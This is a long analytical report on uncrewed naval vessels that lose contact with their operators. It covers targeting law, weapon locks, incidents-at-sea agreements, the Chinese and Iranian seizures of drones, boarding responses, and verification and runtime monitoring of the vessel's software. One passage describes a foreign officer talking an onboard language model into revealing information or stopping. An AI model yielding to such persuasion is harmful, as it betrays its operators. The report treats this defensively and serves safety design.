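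The commander has to distinguish military targets from civilian ships. A disconnected vessel may well be able to identify a large warship in open water by its known radars, but it probably can't make the distinction among small craft near a coast. Under the Sanremo handbook, a navy can require several kinds of identification before an attack, such as a visual sighting, a thermal image and information from other units. A disconnected vessel can't get information from other units, so its software should forgo the attack rather than accept fewer confirmations.

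Even a correctly identified warship may not be a lawful target at that moment. The handbook's targeting checklist covers whether destroying the target would bring a definite military advantage "in current circumstances" and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with that advantage. A vessel can check whether a ferry is nearby, but it can't work out the military value of sinking a frigate when it has received no news of the war for three days. The best substitute is for a commander to decide that value beforehand and forbid any attack when civilian ships are within a set distance.

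The checklist's last step permits the attack but adds a duty to reassess if circumstances change. A vessel out of contact can do this only for changes its sensors detect. If a ferry enters the line of fire or the frigate turns out to be a hospital ship, the sensors may detect it and the software can cancel the attack. Because the sensors cannot detect a ceasefire between the two governments, only an expiry time on the permission to attack helps in that case.

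Accepting surrender is harder still. Forces must not attack people who have surrendered, but ships have no single way of surrendering. A crew may lower the flag, raise a white one, stop the engines or take to the lifeboats. A submarine may surface. The software could hold fire whenever it detects any of these signs, but an enemy could then fake a surrender to lure the vessel into a trap, which is a war crime but would still work. The navy would lose an engagement or perhaps a ship, but that is better than killing people who have given up.

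An uncrewed vessel can't take prisoners or put a crew aboard a captured ship, so an enemy could surrender, wait and sail off. A vessel that fires missiles from over the horizon also can't see a white flag. Crews firing from that distance can't see one either, but they can learn from an aircraft that the enemy has surrendered and hold back the next missile.

Rescue is the duty a lone uncrewed vessel is least able to meet. The US standing rules of engagement require commanders to rescue and care for people in distress at sea. The Geneva Conventions also require all possible measures to rescue survivors after an engagement. A vessel that sinks a frigate may leave a hundred or more people in the water. Dropping rafts and sending a distress call would help some of them, but the vessel can't treat burns or pull an unconscious sailor out of the sea.

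"Possible" is better read as including what the navy could reasonably have put aboard, not just what the vessel carries. Otherwise, a lawyer could argue that a vessel without rafts has no duty to release any, and the navy would benefit from leaving them out. Whether another ship could come should also count. If none can, a commander who sends the vessel to fight alone knows in advance that survivors will mostly be left to drown, and should have to justify that before the vessel departs.

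### Locking the weapons

One proposal avoids most of these problems by locking the vessel's weapons when contact is lost, except against incoming missiles and drones. Nobody is aboard a missile or a drone, so a correct shot kills no one and there is nobody to surrender or rescue. The vessel has only a minute or so to react, which is too little time to wait for a link.

The right that the standing rules say commanders "always retain" belongs to the commander, who is ashore. A commander who decides before departure to lose the vessel rather than let it fire on a small boat has used the judgement that the rules call for. A military lawyer might still object that the lock takes away this right, and the objection is stronger if headquarters imposes the lock against the commander's wishes. Some countries allow headquarters to do this and others may not.

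The part of the exception that covers missiles is sound. An object flying at 300 metres a second, a few metres above the waves and straight at the vessel, is not a civilian aircraft. The software can require all three signs and still have time to fire. It also has to check what lies behind the target, because shells that miss will land beyond it.

Drones are more difficult because many fly at the speed of a light aircraft or a helicopter, and a rescue helicopter may well head straight for a ship that appears to be drifting. Under the US rules for air operations, commanders should consider whether an airborne object is a crewed aircraft or a drone, whether it may be in distress, and whether its pilot may be lost. The rules also list visual and electronic identification difficulties as a reason for care. The exception should therefore cover only drones too small to carry a person, unless a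 camera clearly shows the type.

"Incoming" also has to mean on course to hit the vessel, because many drones near a warship are only watching it. If shooting down an American surveillance drone over international waters was an armed attack, as the United States says, then shooting down another country's is hard to defend. In July 2019, a month after the American drone, a Global Hawk, was shot down, the US Navy said it had destroyed an Iranian drone that approached the warship Boxer, and justified this as self-defence. Boxer had a crew to protect, and the self-defence argument is weaker when an uncrewed vessel fires on a drone that may only be taking pictures.

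The largest gap concerns boats. Uncrewed boats have done a lot of damage in the Black Sea, and the proposal's reason for allowing fire on drones, that nobody is aboard, applies to them too. But from a mile away, an explosive boat can look much like a fishing boat whose owner is lying down. Software that may fire whenever it detects no people will sooner or later kill someone it failed to detect, but without that permission an enemy can sink the vessel with a cheap boat.

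In peacetime the navy should accept that loss. The vessel can still turn away, sound its siren, use water cannon if it has them, and record who attacked it. In a war, however, attackers are more common, and a commander may be able to warn civilian boats out of an area. The commander could then allow fire on small boats inside that area until a fixed hour. The vessel would need that permission before contact fails, and it would have to lock the guns again if it drifted out of the area or could no longer determine its position.

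## Meeting foreign navies and resisting seizure

A vessel that keeps its guns locked in peacetime still has to deal with foreign warships, which may follow it, question it or seize it. Navies have had agreed rules for such meetings since 1972, but wrote them for crewed ships.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the 1960s, American and Soviet forces routinely harassed each other at sea. Pedrozo (2012) lists low passes by aircraft, mock attacks, and "shouldering", or deliberately bumping another ship. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, explains that the talks needed only two nine-day sessions because naval staffs ran them and kept them away from political attention. John Warner, the US Navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei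 Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

Its main provisions are short:

- Ships keep well clear of each other, except when the collision rules require one of them to hold its course and speed. A ship that is watching another must avoid "embarrassing or endangering" it, in the words that Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, quotes from the text.
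- Neither side simulates attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other's ships or aircraft. Ships also may not launch objects towards passing ships or shine searchlights on their bridges.
- Ships in sight of each other use flags, lights and sounds to signal what they are doing and what they intend.
- Each side broadcasts a warning, as a rule three to five days ahead, of any activity that would endanger ships or aircraft.
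- The two navies exchange information about collisions and other incidents, and meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to the other side's non-military ships. The agreement is binding and applies everywhere beyond the territorial sea, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *MCTP 11-10B* (2022), a legal handbook shared with the Navy and Coast Guard. But it has no rules for one submarine meeting another, an omission Smith attributes to American insistence. A large uncrewed submarine such as Orca would therefore get little protection from it while submerged.

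An uncrewed vessel could easily break the aiming ban by accident. On many small gun mounts, the camera and the gun turn together, so a vessel that follows a Russian destroyer with its camera also points a gun at the destroyer. The vessel needs a separate camera for looking at other ships.

### Whether the agreement worked

Pedrozo writes that the agreement "all but eliminated" unsafe behaviour between the two navies for the next forty years. An early test came in 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in a war but did not fight each other.

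CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) is more restrained. It concludes that the agreement made collisions and near-collisions rarer and less severe but didn't end them. It notes that Soviet warships were shouldering American ones again in the 1980s, and gives the example of February 1988, when two Soviet ships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. Whether this breached the agreement is debatable, because it happened within 12 nautical miles of the Soviet coast and the agreement then covered only the high seas.

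The records have gaps too. In 2022 the U.S. Navy told its commanders that they were underreporting incidents with Russian forces, which weakened the American position at the annual meetings. If captains in the 1970s also began reporting a smaller share of incidents, some of the recorded improvement may not have been real.

Even a real drop doesn't prove that the agreement caused it. The two governments signed while their relations were improving, which would have made captains more careful anyway. The Soviet Navy was also becoming an ocean-going fleet with expensive ships to lose. And there is no similar pair of rival navies without an agreement to compare them with.

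The annual review is the part most likely to have made a difference. A captain who knew that his own admirals would see photographs of a reckless turn had a good reason not to make it. The people who write an uncrewed vessel's behaviour specification also have careers to protect, and the vessel's cameras would provide better evidence. U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* notes that cheap cameras, radar and GPS have made it much easier to measure distances and document infractions than it was in 1972.

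The meetings depend on the two countries being willing to talk. American and Russian delegations celebrated the agreement's fortieth anniversary together in Washington. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, found no sign of a similar event for the fiftieth, which fell three months after Russia invaded Ukraine.

### The rules of 2014

The western Pacific has a weaker arrangement, the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), which the 21 members of a regional naval forum adopted in Qingdao, China, on 22 April 2014. New Zealand first proposed it in 1994, according to Zhou's *Avoiding Incidents at Sea* (2014). Navies that follow it keep a safe speed and distance and avoid pointing guns, missiles or fire-control radars at each other. A draft that Reuters obtained and Marine Link described also covered green, yellow and red flares and listed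 English terms for radio calls.

The United States, China, Russia and Japan all take part in the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), but it is not legally binding. *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations* explains that CUES also covers only naval ships and aircraft, while most incidents in the East and South China Seas involve coast guards and other civilian agencies.

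Later in 2014, the American and Chinese defence ministries signed a memorandum on encounters between their forces. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) recognises in its preamble that the collision regulations apply to both countries' naval ships. The memorandum is non-binding, but both countries are bound by the regulations anyway. A 2015 annex on aircraft says the parties should follow the rules "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements", according to The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015). A captain can use that exception to justify almost any departure from the rules. CNAS counts several risky approaches by Chinese warships as violations of the two countries' understandings.

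A less famous agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, on dangerous military activities, may matter more for lost contact. It entered into force in 1990 and still applies to Russia, but China isn't a party to it. According to the U.S. Marine Corps handbook, it covers interference with command and control networks "in a manner hazardous to the other party". Jamming an uncrewed ship's link in a crowded strait would seem to qualify.

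All these rules assume that somebody is on the bridge. The U.S. 7th Fleet's *7th Fleet Ships Emphasize CUES Training* (2014) describes a bridge watch team practising the code by calling the other ship on the radio and sounding five short blasts. The 1972 ban on searchlights protects the eyes of the officer steering the ship. An uncrewed vessel's cameras need the same protection, and CNAS recommends an agreement not to blind such sensors. CUES mentions uncrewed aircraft, but CNAS concludes that existing agreements need amending to cover uncrewed surface ships.

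### A frigate calls

Suppose an unarmed American vessel has been out of contact for four days and is crossing the Philippine Sea at 12 knots. A foreign frigate appears 10 nautical miles behind it, traveling at 25 knots. The frigate will catch up in about 46 minutes.

A foreign frigate first calls the uncrewed vessel on VHF channel 16, the common calling and distress channel, and asks for its name, nationality and intentions. Speech-recognition software can pick out these questions, and the vessel can play a recorded answer: *This is a United States government vessel with nobody aboard. It follows the collision regulations and is holding its present course. Please keep clear and do not board.* The vessel can broadcast the same identity through AIS, the automatic system ships use to report their names and positions.

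Twenty minutes later, the frigate flashes a signal lamp and hoists flags. A camera can read both. In the international code, flag K means "I wish to communicate with you", and the vessel can reply by flashing its own lamp. L is an order to stop at once, and SQ3 is an order to stop for boarding. On the high seas, a foreign warship has no right to give either order to a government ship on non-commercial service, so the vessel should keep going and repeat its recording.

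The flag U, which means "You are running into danger", is harder to deal with because the warning may be true. The other navy could have announced a live-firing exercise ahead after the vessel lost contact. A detour of a few miles is worth making to avoid that risk. But if the vessel obeyed every warning, the frigate's crew could send it anywhere they liked, so the specification should limit how far the vessel can be diverted from its route by such warnings in a day.

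The frigate's captain may also be questioning the vessel mainly to study its answers. CNAS points out that a navy can deliberately provoke an uncrewed craft to learn how its software reacts, which is a good reason to limit the vessel to a few fixed replies. A language model could hold a much better conversation, but a foreign officer who kept talking to it for an hour might persuade it to reveal information or agree to stop.

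If the vessel doesn't answer, the captain has to guess why. Silence may look like hostile intent, a possibility covered in the rules of engagement, or like a broken-down ship in need of help. It can also give the captain a legal reason to board, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship board a foreign ship on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it has no nationality. That power doesn't extend to ships with complete immunity, but a dark, silent vessel with no flag doesn't look like one of them.

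The vessel should broadcast the same recorded message all the time, whether or not the link works. Other ships then know to expect no human judgement from the vessel, and a thief can't use the message to work out whether the link is down. CNAS recommends creating a way to signal loss of control, which would make other ships safer but would also reveal to a thief that nobody is watching. If the vessel can't steer or see, it should show the two red lights as any other ship would.

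A vessel that has lost contact needs different default behavior within 12 nautical miles of a foreign coast. Ships have a right of innocent passage there, which the United States extends to uncrewed ships that properly fly its flag. Passage must be continuous, and a ship may stop only for ordinary navigation, an emergency or a rescue. Surveying or gathering intelligence makes the passage non-innocent, and submarines must travel on the surface. A vessel that pauses or continues a survey by default can therefore lose the right of passage if it drifts into these waters.

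A coastal state may order a warship that ignores its rules to leave the territorial sea immediately. A vessel that has lost contact with its operators should obey that order without checking who sent it, as long as its own position data place it inside the territorial sea and the way out to sea is clear. Leaving does little harm even if the order is a trick.

### Warship, ship or piece of equipment

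Under the Law of the Sea Convention, a warship must belong to a country's armed forces, carry marks of its nationality, and have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. Lawyers disagree about whether the officer and crew have to be aboard. The U.S. Marine Corps handbook takes the American view that they don't, so people can command and crew a warship remotely. *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships* (Imura) considers the question unsettled. *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems* (Nasu and Letts, 2020) asks whether some armed craft are closer to torpedoes or mines than to warships.

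Losing the link makes the American view harder to defend, because the remote crew can no longer control the vessel. The view is probably still right, because command is a legal responsibility that a captain keeps even while asleep. But the argument gets weaker as the days pass, and it is weakest for warships' wartime powers, such as stopping and searching merchant ships. The handbook requires military personnel to direct and carry out those acts, so a vessel out of contact shouldn't attempt them.

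The 1972 agreement has much the same problem. It applies to warships, which it defines as having a crew under naval discipline, and to naval auxiliaries, the support ships that a navy owns or controls. The definition of auxiliaries doesn't mention a crew, so a navy could classify its uncrewed vessels as auxiliaries to get the agreement's protection without having to argue that they are warships.

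In peacetime, a vessel doesn't have to be a warship to be immune from arrest, search and inspection by other countries. The immunity also covers any vessel that a government owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial government work. The United States claims this immunity for all the Navy's uncrewed systems, whether or not they count as ships.

Other countries don't have to accept that claim for a two-metre glider. Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, found that the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all treat uncrewed craft as ships or vessels in at least some circumstances. Britain registered 23 as vessels in 2021. But the researchers concluded that there isn't yet enough agreement worldwide to make this customary law. They warn that a hostile country can deny that a craft is a vessel and then argue that the Law of the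 Sea Convention doesn't protect it.

Even if an uncrewed vessel isn't legally a ship, another navy may not take it, just as it may not take a government's buoy. But immunity only gives the owner grounds to complain after a seizure, and the owner can't complain until it learns that the vessel is gone.

### The craft that China and Iran took

On 15 December 2016, the US survey ship Bowditch was recovering underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese naval ship sent out a small boat, picked up one of the gliders and left with it, although the Bowditch's crew radioed to ask for it back. The US government called the glider "a sovereign immune vessel of the United States", as Fletcher and colleagues recount, and demanded its immediate return. China's defence ministry answered that its sailors had found an unidentified device and examined it to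 protect passing ships, and it complained about American surveillance. China returned the glider five days after taking it.

Iran tried twice in 2022 to seize Saildrone Explorers, seven-metre craft that sail by wind and carry cameras and other sensors. On the night of 29 August, a Revolutionary Guard ship took one in tow in the Persian Gulf. It released the craft about four hours later, after an American patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. On 1 September, an Iranian frigate lifted two more out of the southern Red Sea. Two US destroyers pursued the frigate, and the Iranians put the craft back in the water the next day. Iran said the drones had been a danger to shipping. The US Navy denied this and reported that the cameras were missing when it recovered the craft.

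China and Iran gave the same excuse, which is plausible enough when the object is small and uncrewed. A vessel that answers its radio, broadcasts its identity and steers around other ships is much harder to describe as floating debris.

Markings also matter, because a navy that leaves its name off a glider to keep it secret can't easily ask for it back. In December 2020, an Indonesian fisherman found a glider near the island of Selayar that resembled a Chinese model. The Indonesian navy said the glider carried no sign of its origin and took it away to study.

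The US got all its craft back within days, and its crewed ships were close by each time. A vessel alone in mid-ocean has no crewed ship nearby to witness a seizure. If it has already been silent for four days, its operators learn nothing from a fifth, and they may not suspect a theft until it fails to appear at its meeting point. By then, the other navy could have taken it apart and denied ever having seen it. The agreements wouldn't help much either, since China took the glider two years after adopting CUES, and Iran has never been part of it.

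### What to do when someone comes aboard

The rules of engagement govern whether the vessel may shoot at boarders. The case against shooting in peacetime is strong, and the vessel has other options.

| Response | What it protects | Risk of escalation | Environmental risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm by siren, light and radio | Evidence, sometimes the vessel | Very low | None |
| Evasion | The vessel | Moderate, if it hits a boat | Low, unless it collides |
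| Erasing data | Codes and recordings | Very low | None |
| Disabling equipment | Some of the technology | Low, unless it injures someone | Moderate, if it leaves the vessel adrift |
| Scuttling | Most of the hardware | High, if people are aboard | High |

An alarm has to get past the fault or jammer that cut the link. The vessel could release a small buoy that carries the last photographs and waits a few hours before transmitting, since the boarders will probably have left with their jammer by then. The message should go to the navy on a separate security channel, because an ordinary distress beacon would send rescuers to search for a crew when there is none aboard.

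Evasion rarely works against a frigate, which can go twice as fast. It works better against the small boat the frigate sends over, because coming alongside a ship that keeps turning is unpleasant in calm water and dangerous in a swell. But if the boat capsizes and a sailor drowns, the navy that owns the uncrewed ship has a far worse problem than losing it. Smooth sides without handholds, locked hatches and no convenient place to fasten a tow rope delay boarders with much less danger to them.

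The vessel doesn't need to erase most of its data quickly if it encrypts its recordings with a public key as it makes them and the private key stays ashore. Someone who steals the disk then can't read the recordings, but the navy can if it recovers the vessel. The vessel has to erase only the secret keys it needs for its own work, which are short and take a fraction of a second to delete. But a false alarm, such as a heavy wave setting off the hatch sensor, would make the loss of contact permanent if the vessel erased the keys it needs to read its orders. It should therefore erase the keys for navigation and basic orders last.

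Disabling the engine is usually a poor idea. The frigate can tow the vessel anyway, and if the boarders give up, they leave a drifting ship full of fuel. Burning out a sensor or a radio makes more sense, provided it can't start a fire near the boarders.

Scuttling is the surest way to keep secret hardware out of foreign hands, at least in deep water. Even there, recovery is possible, as the CIA showed in 1974 when it raised part of a Soviet submarine from a depth of about 5,000 metres. Scuttling also puts tens of tonnes of diesel, and perhaps missiles, into the sea, and it may drown boarders who are below deck when the valves open. Timing can affect who owns the wreck because, in the American view, a sunken warship remains its government's property unless an enemy captured it before it sank.

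In an invented example, each of the 30 vessels in the earlier fleet is out of contact for 20 days a year, and the boarding sensors wrongly trigger scuttling once in 1,000 vessel-days. The navy would sink 0.6 of its own ships a year by mistake, at a cost of $24 million. If somebody seizes a vessel once every five years and half the seized vessels come back, scuttling also costs $4 million a year in ships that the navy would have recovered. To be worthwhile, scuttling would have to protect secrets worth $140 million per seizure. With sensors ten times as reliable, the figure is still $32 million. Because the vessel can erase its data without sinking, the secrets in its hardware alone would have to be worth that much.

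Few vessels carry such hardware, and a navy that owns one should think carefully before sending it out of contact in peacetime. On other vessels, scuttling should stay switched off unless a commander has enabled it for a particular wartime mission. Even then, the vessel should first sound a loud warning and give boarders time to get off.

### An agreement for uncrewed vessels

In a 2021 CNAS report, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. They wanted it to reduce the risk of accidental escalation and the doubt about how far a human intended what a machine did. That doubt is especially large when a vessel has lost contact, because its own government may not know what it did or why.

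The idea has led to research but apparently not to negotiations. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether such an agreement was feasible. At a workshop that followed, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before. CNAS published its detailed proposals in 2024. In 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* still presented the agreement as something countries could create. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, but it states shared principles and doesn't cover how a warship should respond to an uncrewed vessel that has lost contact with its operators.

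Thomas Shugart, who made the detailed proposals, suggested that the United States first announce its own rules for uncrewed craft, alongside allies that already follow CUES. It would then seek modest additions to its understandings with China, and only later attempt a full agreement. That agreement would set radio frequencies for talking to uncrewed craft and ban putting nuclear weapons aboard them. Either side could exempt its uncrewed craft from everything except the nuclear ban, at any time and for as long as it needed to.

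That exemption may be necessary to get any country to sign, but it means the rules could stop applying in a crisis. Shugart accepts this and thinks their main use is to prevent a crisis from starting. He also doubts that any agreement would have stopped the Russian fighter that hit an American drone over the Black Sea in March 2023 and caused it to crash. Harassing an uncrewed craft poses little risk to anyone's life, which makes restraint harder to enforce than it was between crewed warships in 1972. SIPRI's *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023) says it is uncertain how well even the existing arrangements will handle the close encounters it predicts.

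Verification is another obstacle to an agreement. A foreign navy can observe a vessel's lights, markings, movements and broadcasts, but not whether a person is steering or under what conditions the software would open fire, which it would most like to know. Governments that don't trust each other would have little reason to believe promises about either, so an agreement is more likely to last if it covers only what navies can observe for themselves.

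Lost contact could be a good place to start an agreement. China and Iran both said they had picked up the craft for safety, and a rule could be based on that reason. Any navy that removes an uncrewed vessel from the water as a hazard would have to tell the owner within 24 hours, through the naval attachés who already exchange reports under the 1972 agreement, and return it unopened within, say, ten days. In exchange, every uncrewed vessel would have to carry clear markings and broadcast its nationality. A government that refused these terms would find it harder to use the safety excuse next time. Vessels under emission control couldn't broadcast, so navies would probably accept that requirement only in peacetime and only for craft they don't mind others seeing.

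## Checking the behaviour before the vessel sails

If a vessel meets a foreign frigate on its fourth day without contact, nobody can correct mistakes in the behaviour specification it is following. The navy has to find those mistakes before departure, and the first step is to write each rule precisely enough for a test to show whether the vessel broke it.

### From a sentence to a condition

Take the rule "after 72 hours of silence, release no weapon and head for the meeting point". (The figure is only an example, and much longer than the ten-minute weapons limit in the earlier specification.) Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators like "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. If *s* is the number of hours since the last valid message, a first version is:

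*Always: if s ≥ 72, the vessel releases no weapon and its destination is the meeting point.*

The weapons half is easy to test, because a single launch at hour 73 breaks it. The movement half isn't, because a vessel could set the right destination and then circle for a week without ever breaking the condition. It needs a deadline:

*Always: if s reaches 72, then within 120 hours the vessel arrives or contact returns.*

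"No weapon" also needs a definition. If the navy wants the guns to keep firing at incoming missiles, the condition has to include that exception, or the vessel will fail the test for doing what its designers intended.

A worse gap appears if *s* is the vessel's own count, because a false message that the vessel accepts resets it to zero. The vessel could then fire on the tenth day of silence without breaking the condition. The same happens if its computer restarts after a power failure and begins counting again from zero. The test should therefore measure *s* from the last message the station really sent, a time that the people running a simulation can know even though the vessel can't.

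The vessel may also be unable to reach the meeting point because of a new minefield or a shortage of fuel. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends designing each task with a fallback in case it fails. Software can find some of these failures in advance. In an example from *SkiNet-Sim* (2026), a ground robot had to visit three waypoints 15 metres apart, using 1 percent of its battery per metre and keeping more than 30 percent in reserve. The program reported that the mission could not succeed and showed the sequence of steps that led to the failure. A navy could use the same method to check whether a vessel has enough fuel to reach each meeting point on its list.

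Finally, two sensible rules can contradict each other. *Mission Planning and Safety Assessment for Pipeline Inspection Using Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2024) gives a condition requiring an inspection craft to keep station whenever its battery is low. If the craft also followed the 72-hour rule, a low battery on day four would require it to both stay where it is and leave. Someone has to rank the rules before departure. Avoiding a collision should probably come first, then preserving power, then reaching the meeting point. The weapons rule doesn't need to be ranked, because holding fire never prevents the vessel from steering.

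### Checking every state of a model

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) separates three activities that people often call testing. Testing in the strict sense checks selected cases, verification proves that a condition holds in every case, and falsification searches for a case that breaks it.

Model checking is a kind of verification in which a program follows every possible sequence of steps from the vessel's initial state and reports any path that breaks a condition. *Model Checking for Decision Making System of Long Endurance Unmanned Surface Vehicle* applies it to the station-keeping boat described earlier, which in the model could also meet other ships, break down or run short of power. The model had about 209,000 reachable states. The program checked 14 conditions in 0.632 seconds and found that three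 were false.

One of the three conditions required the boat to keep station as soon as it lost its link. The program found a case in which the link failed while another ship was on a collision course, and the boat avoided the ship before keeping station. The researchers concluded that the behaviour was right and the condition was too simple, which seems correct.

The same near-collision also appears to break the condition that a boat without a link goes to standby or station keeping, but that condition passed. Perhaps it allowed the boat to get there eventually rather than at the next step, but a reader can't tell because the paper prints only its first condition in formal logic. Under the paper's written rules, the boat starts collision avoidance only while communication is good, which doesn't match what the program found. The model apparently differs from the written rules, and a proof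 about a model gives little assurance about a vessel that runs something else.

The model assumes perfect sensors and has no clock, since it treats the link as either up or down. Adding a 72-hour clock could increase the number of states to about 15 million if it counts in hours, or 54 billion if it counts in seconds. Careful encoding can greatly reduce the number of states. *BehaVerify* (2026) checks behaviour trees, which arrange a robot's decisions as branching tasks. One test tree with 263 nodes had about 2²²⁶ possible states in a naive encoding and about 2¹⁰ in a better one.

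Some quantities, such as fuel, vary continuously. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) covers an underwater vehicle whose "Last Response Engine" monitors its behaviour and enforces safety limits. The model checker couldn't handle the engine's real-number settings, so the researchers used a theorem prover, which derives a result by logical deduction instead of visiting states. They proved that the engine never gets stuck without a next step. This is useful, but it doesn't rule out the engine choosing the wrong step.

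Verification can also cover plans. *GRAVITAS* (2019) proved that its example planner for an underwater survey craft never produces a plan that hits an obstacle, exhausts the battery or surfaces within three units of distance of a hostile vessel. The last property is close to what a naval submarine needs. The proof covers only the plan, so a current can still carry the craft off the planned route.

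### Simulation and injected faults

A simulator can include currents, waves and worn-out engines, and it can run much faster than real time. At 1,000 times normal speed, a five-day voyage takes 7.2 minutes, so a hundred computers can run 10,000 voyages in 12 hours.

Simulations may make conditions at sea too easy. According to *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (2026), many existing frameworks emphasise normal operating conditions and simplified surroundings. Simulated radio links can also be too reliable. Saglam and colleagues made their radio measurements partly so that simulators could reproduce real links. At 7 miles, their full-speed test sometimes hung for over a minute or lost the connection completely, so they capped the data rate to get consistent results. A simulator based only on those consistent results would leave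 out the hangs and lost connections, which are the failures that matter most here.

Fault injection means causing failures on purpose, and what it tests depends on where the testers inject the fault. Unplugging an antenna tests whether the vessel detects the loss and how it responds, while setting "link lost" in the software tests only the response.

Two faults together can do harm that neither would do alone. Suppose a vessel loses its link at hour 0 and turns at hour 72 for a meeting point 600 nautical miles away, at 12 knots (all numbers are invented). From hour 60, false satellite signals shift its apparent position by half a mile every hour. With only this fault, it stops at hour 122, 31 miles from the meeting point, and a recovery ship that searches out to 40 miles finds it. An engine fault that limits it to 6 knots from hour 80 would, by itself, only make it late. With both faults,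 its navigation system still shows it arriving within the 120 hours allowed for the passage, but it is 52 miles from the meeting point and the recovery ship misses it.

Published tests cover parts of this. *A real/fast-time simulator for impact assessment of spoofing & jamming attacks* (2024) describes a tool that feeds jamming and false signals to real or simulated satellite receivers. Its developers also demonstrated such attacks on an experimental aircraft in flight. *Towards a Unified Cybersecurity Testing Lab for Satellite, Aerospace, Avionics, Maritime, Drone* (2023) reports 11 tests on 19 setups of AIS, the position-reporting system for ships. Denial-of-service attacks affected about 89 percent of the setups. Neither result shows how a whole vessel would handle several faults over a week.

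Testing every combination of faults is impractical. With ten kinds of fault, there are 120 ways to choose three. If each fault can begin in any hour of a five-day voyage, there are about 207 million cases, which would take the hundred computers about 28 years to run.

### Searching for the worst case

Adversarial search uses an optimising program to look for cases that end badly. Sitorus and colleagues trained one to steer two ships towards a third that carried a simplified collision-avoidance system. Each hostile ship could take up to five new waypoints and had a limit on how sharply it could turn. The training also discouraged erratic steering. Over five training runs, the best method caused a collision in an average of 66.8 out of 100 traffic cases. Each run took an average of 5.4 days on 64 processor cores.

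That doesn't mean two voyages in three would end in a collision, because ordinary ships don't try to hit anyone. A failed search also doesn't prove that a vessel is safe, because in some cases the hostile ships were too slow or too far away to reach the third.

Sitorus and colleagues then changed the collision-avoidance system so that it turned to port instead of starboard. The trained program's success rate at causing collisions fell from 68 to 19 percent, mostly because it had trained against the old software. After more training on both versions, it caused collisions in 55 percent of cases with either one. A navy that had just updated its software might have mistaken the initial drop for a great improvement.

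To test how the vessel handles lost contact, the search program should also control the communications link. It would probably rediscover that an occasional heartbeat can keep a timer from running out. More usefully, it might find cases engineers are less likely to think of, such as a brief outage that begins during a computer restart when the engine is already running hot.

### A simple monitor over complex software

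No search finds every mistake, so a vessel also needs protection against those that remain. A runtime monitor is a small program that checks the main software during the voyage and overrides it when the software is about to break a condition.

In *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021), a program that had learned to steer by trial and error followed the collision rules in all 100 simulated episodes of each of three encounter types. The researchers warned that this did not guarantee compliance in more complex traffic. In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) added a layer that restricted such a program to actions it had verified as complying with the rules.

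Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on Spec*, built a monitor that allows for uncertainty. It calculates the best and worst values of a condition over a set of positions and speeds that another ship could plausibly reach, given waves and other disturbances. The monitor can treat the condition as met if even the worst value satisfies it, broken if even the best value fails, and undecided otherwise. A head-on encounter, for example, counts as needing a manoeuvre only if it persists throughout an interval from 1 to 2.5 seconds ahead. In tests with model ships 1 and 2.6 metres long, the monitor detected risk better than existing measures, including in waves. Scaled up to a 45-metre ship, the interval would reach about 17 seconds ahead, so this kind of monitor can prevent a bad turn but can't be used to check whether a week's plan makes sense.

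A monitor is well suited to enforcing the weapons half of the 72-hour rule. A separate small computer, with its own clock and battery, could control a switch in the firing circuit and open it at hour 72. Its core logic needs only the hour (0 to 72), whether a valid message has arrived, and whether the main software is sending a request to fire. These inputs have 73 × 2 × 2 = 292 combinations, few enough for a person to read through. The code that checks signatures is larger and needs its own tests.

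Movement is harder to monitor than weapons use, because no single action is always safe. A vessel can hold fire at any moment, but if it stops, it may drift onto rocks. A movement monitor also needs the vessel's position, and if it uses the same satellite receiver as the main software, one false signal will give both the wrong position.

### Why days differ from hours

Small errors grow with time. If a vessel has lost satellite navigation and its estimate of the current is wrong by 0.2 knots, its estimated position is off by 0.2 nautical miles after an hour and 24 after five days. A film of salt that cuts a camera's remaining range by 5 percent each day is barely noticeable on the first day, but by day 20 the camera has about a third of its original range.

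Software can also fail because it has been running for a long time. A common kind of counter, a signed 32-bit number of milliseconds, overflows after 24.9 days, well within Sea Hunter's 35-day range. If the software uses it to measure time without contact, the result could turn negative and the 72-hour rule might never take effect. A faster-than-real-time simulation of the real code would catch this if it covered 25 days. Other faults, such as a log that slowly fills the disk or a program that uses a little more memory each hour, may appear only when the actual computer runs for as long as the voyage.

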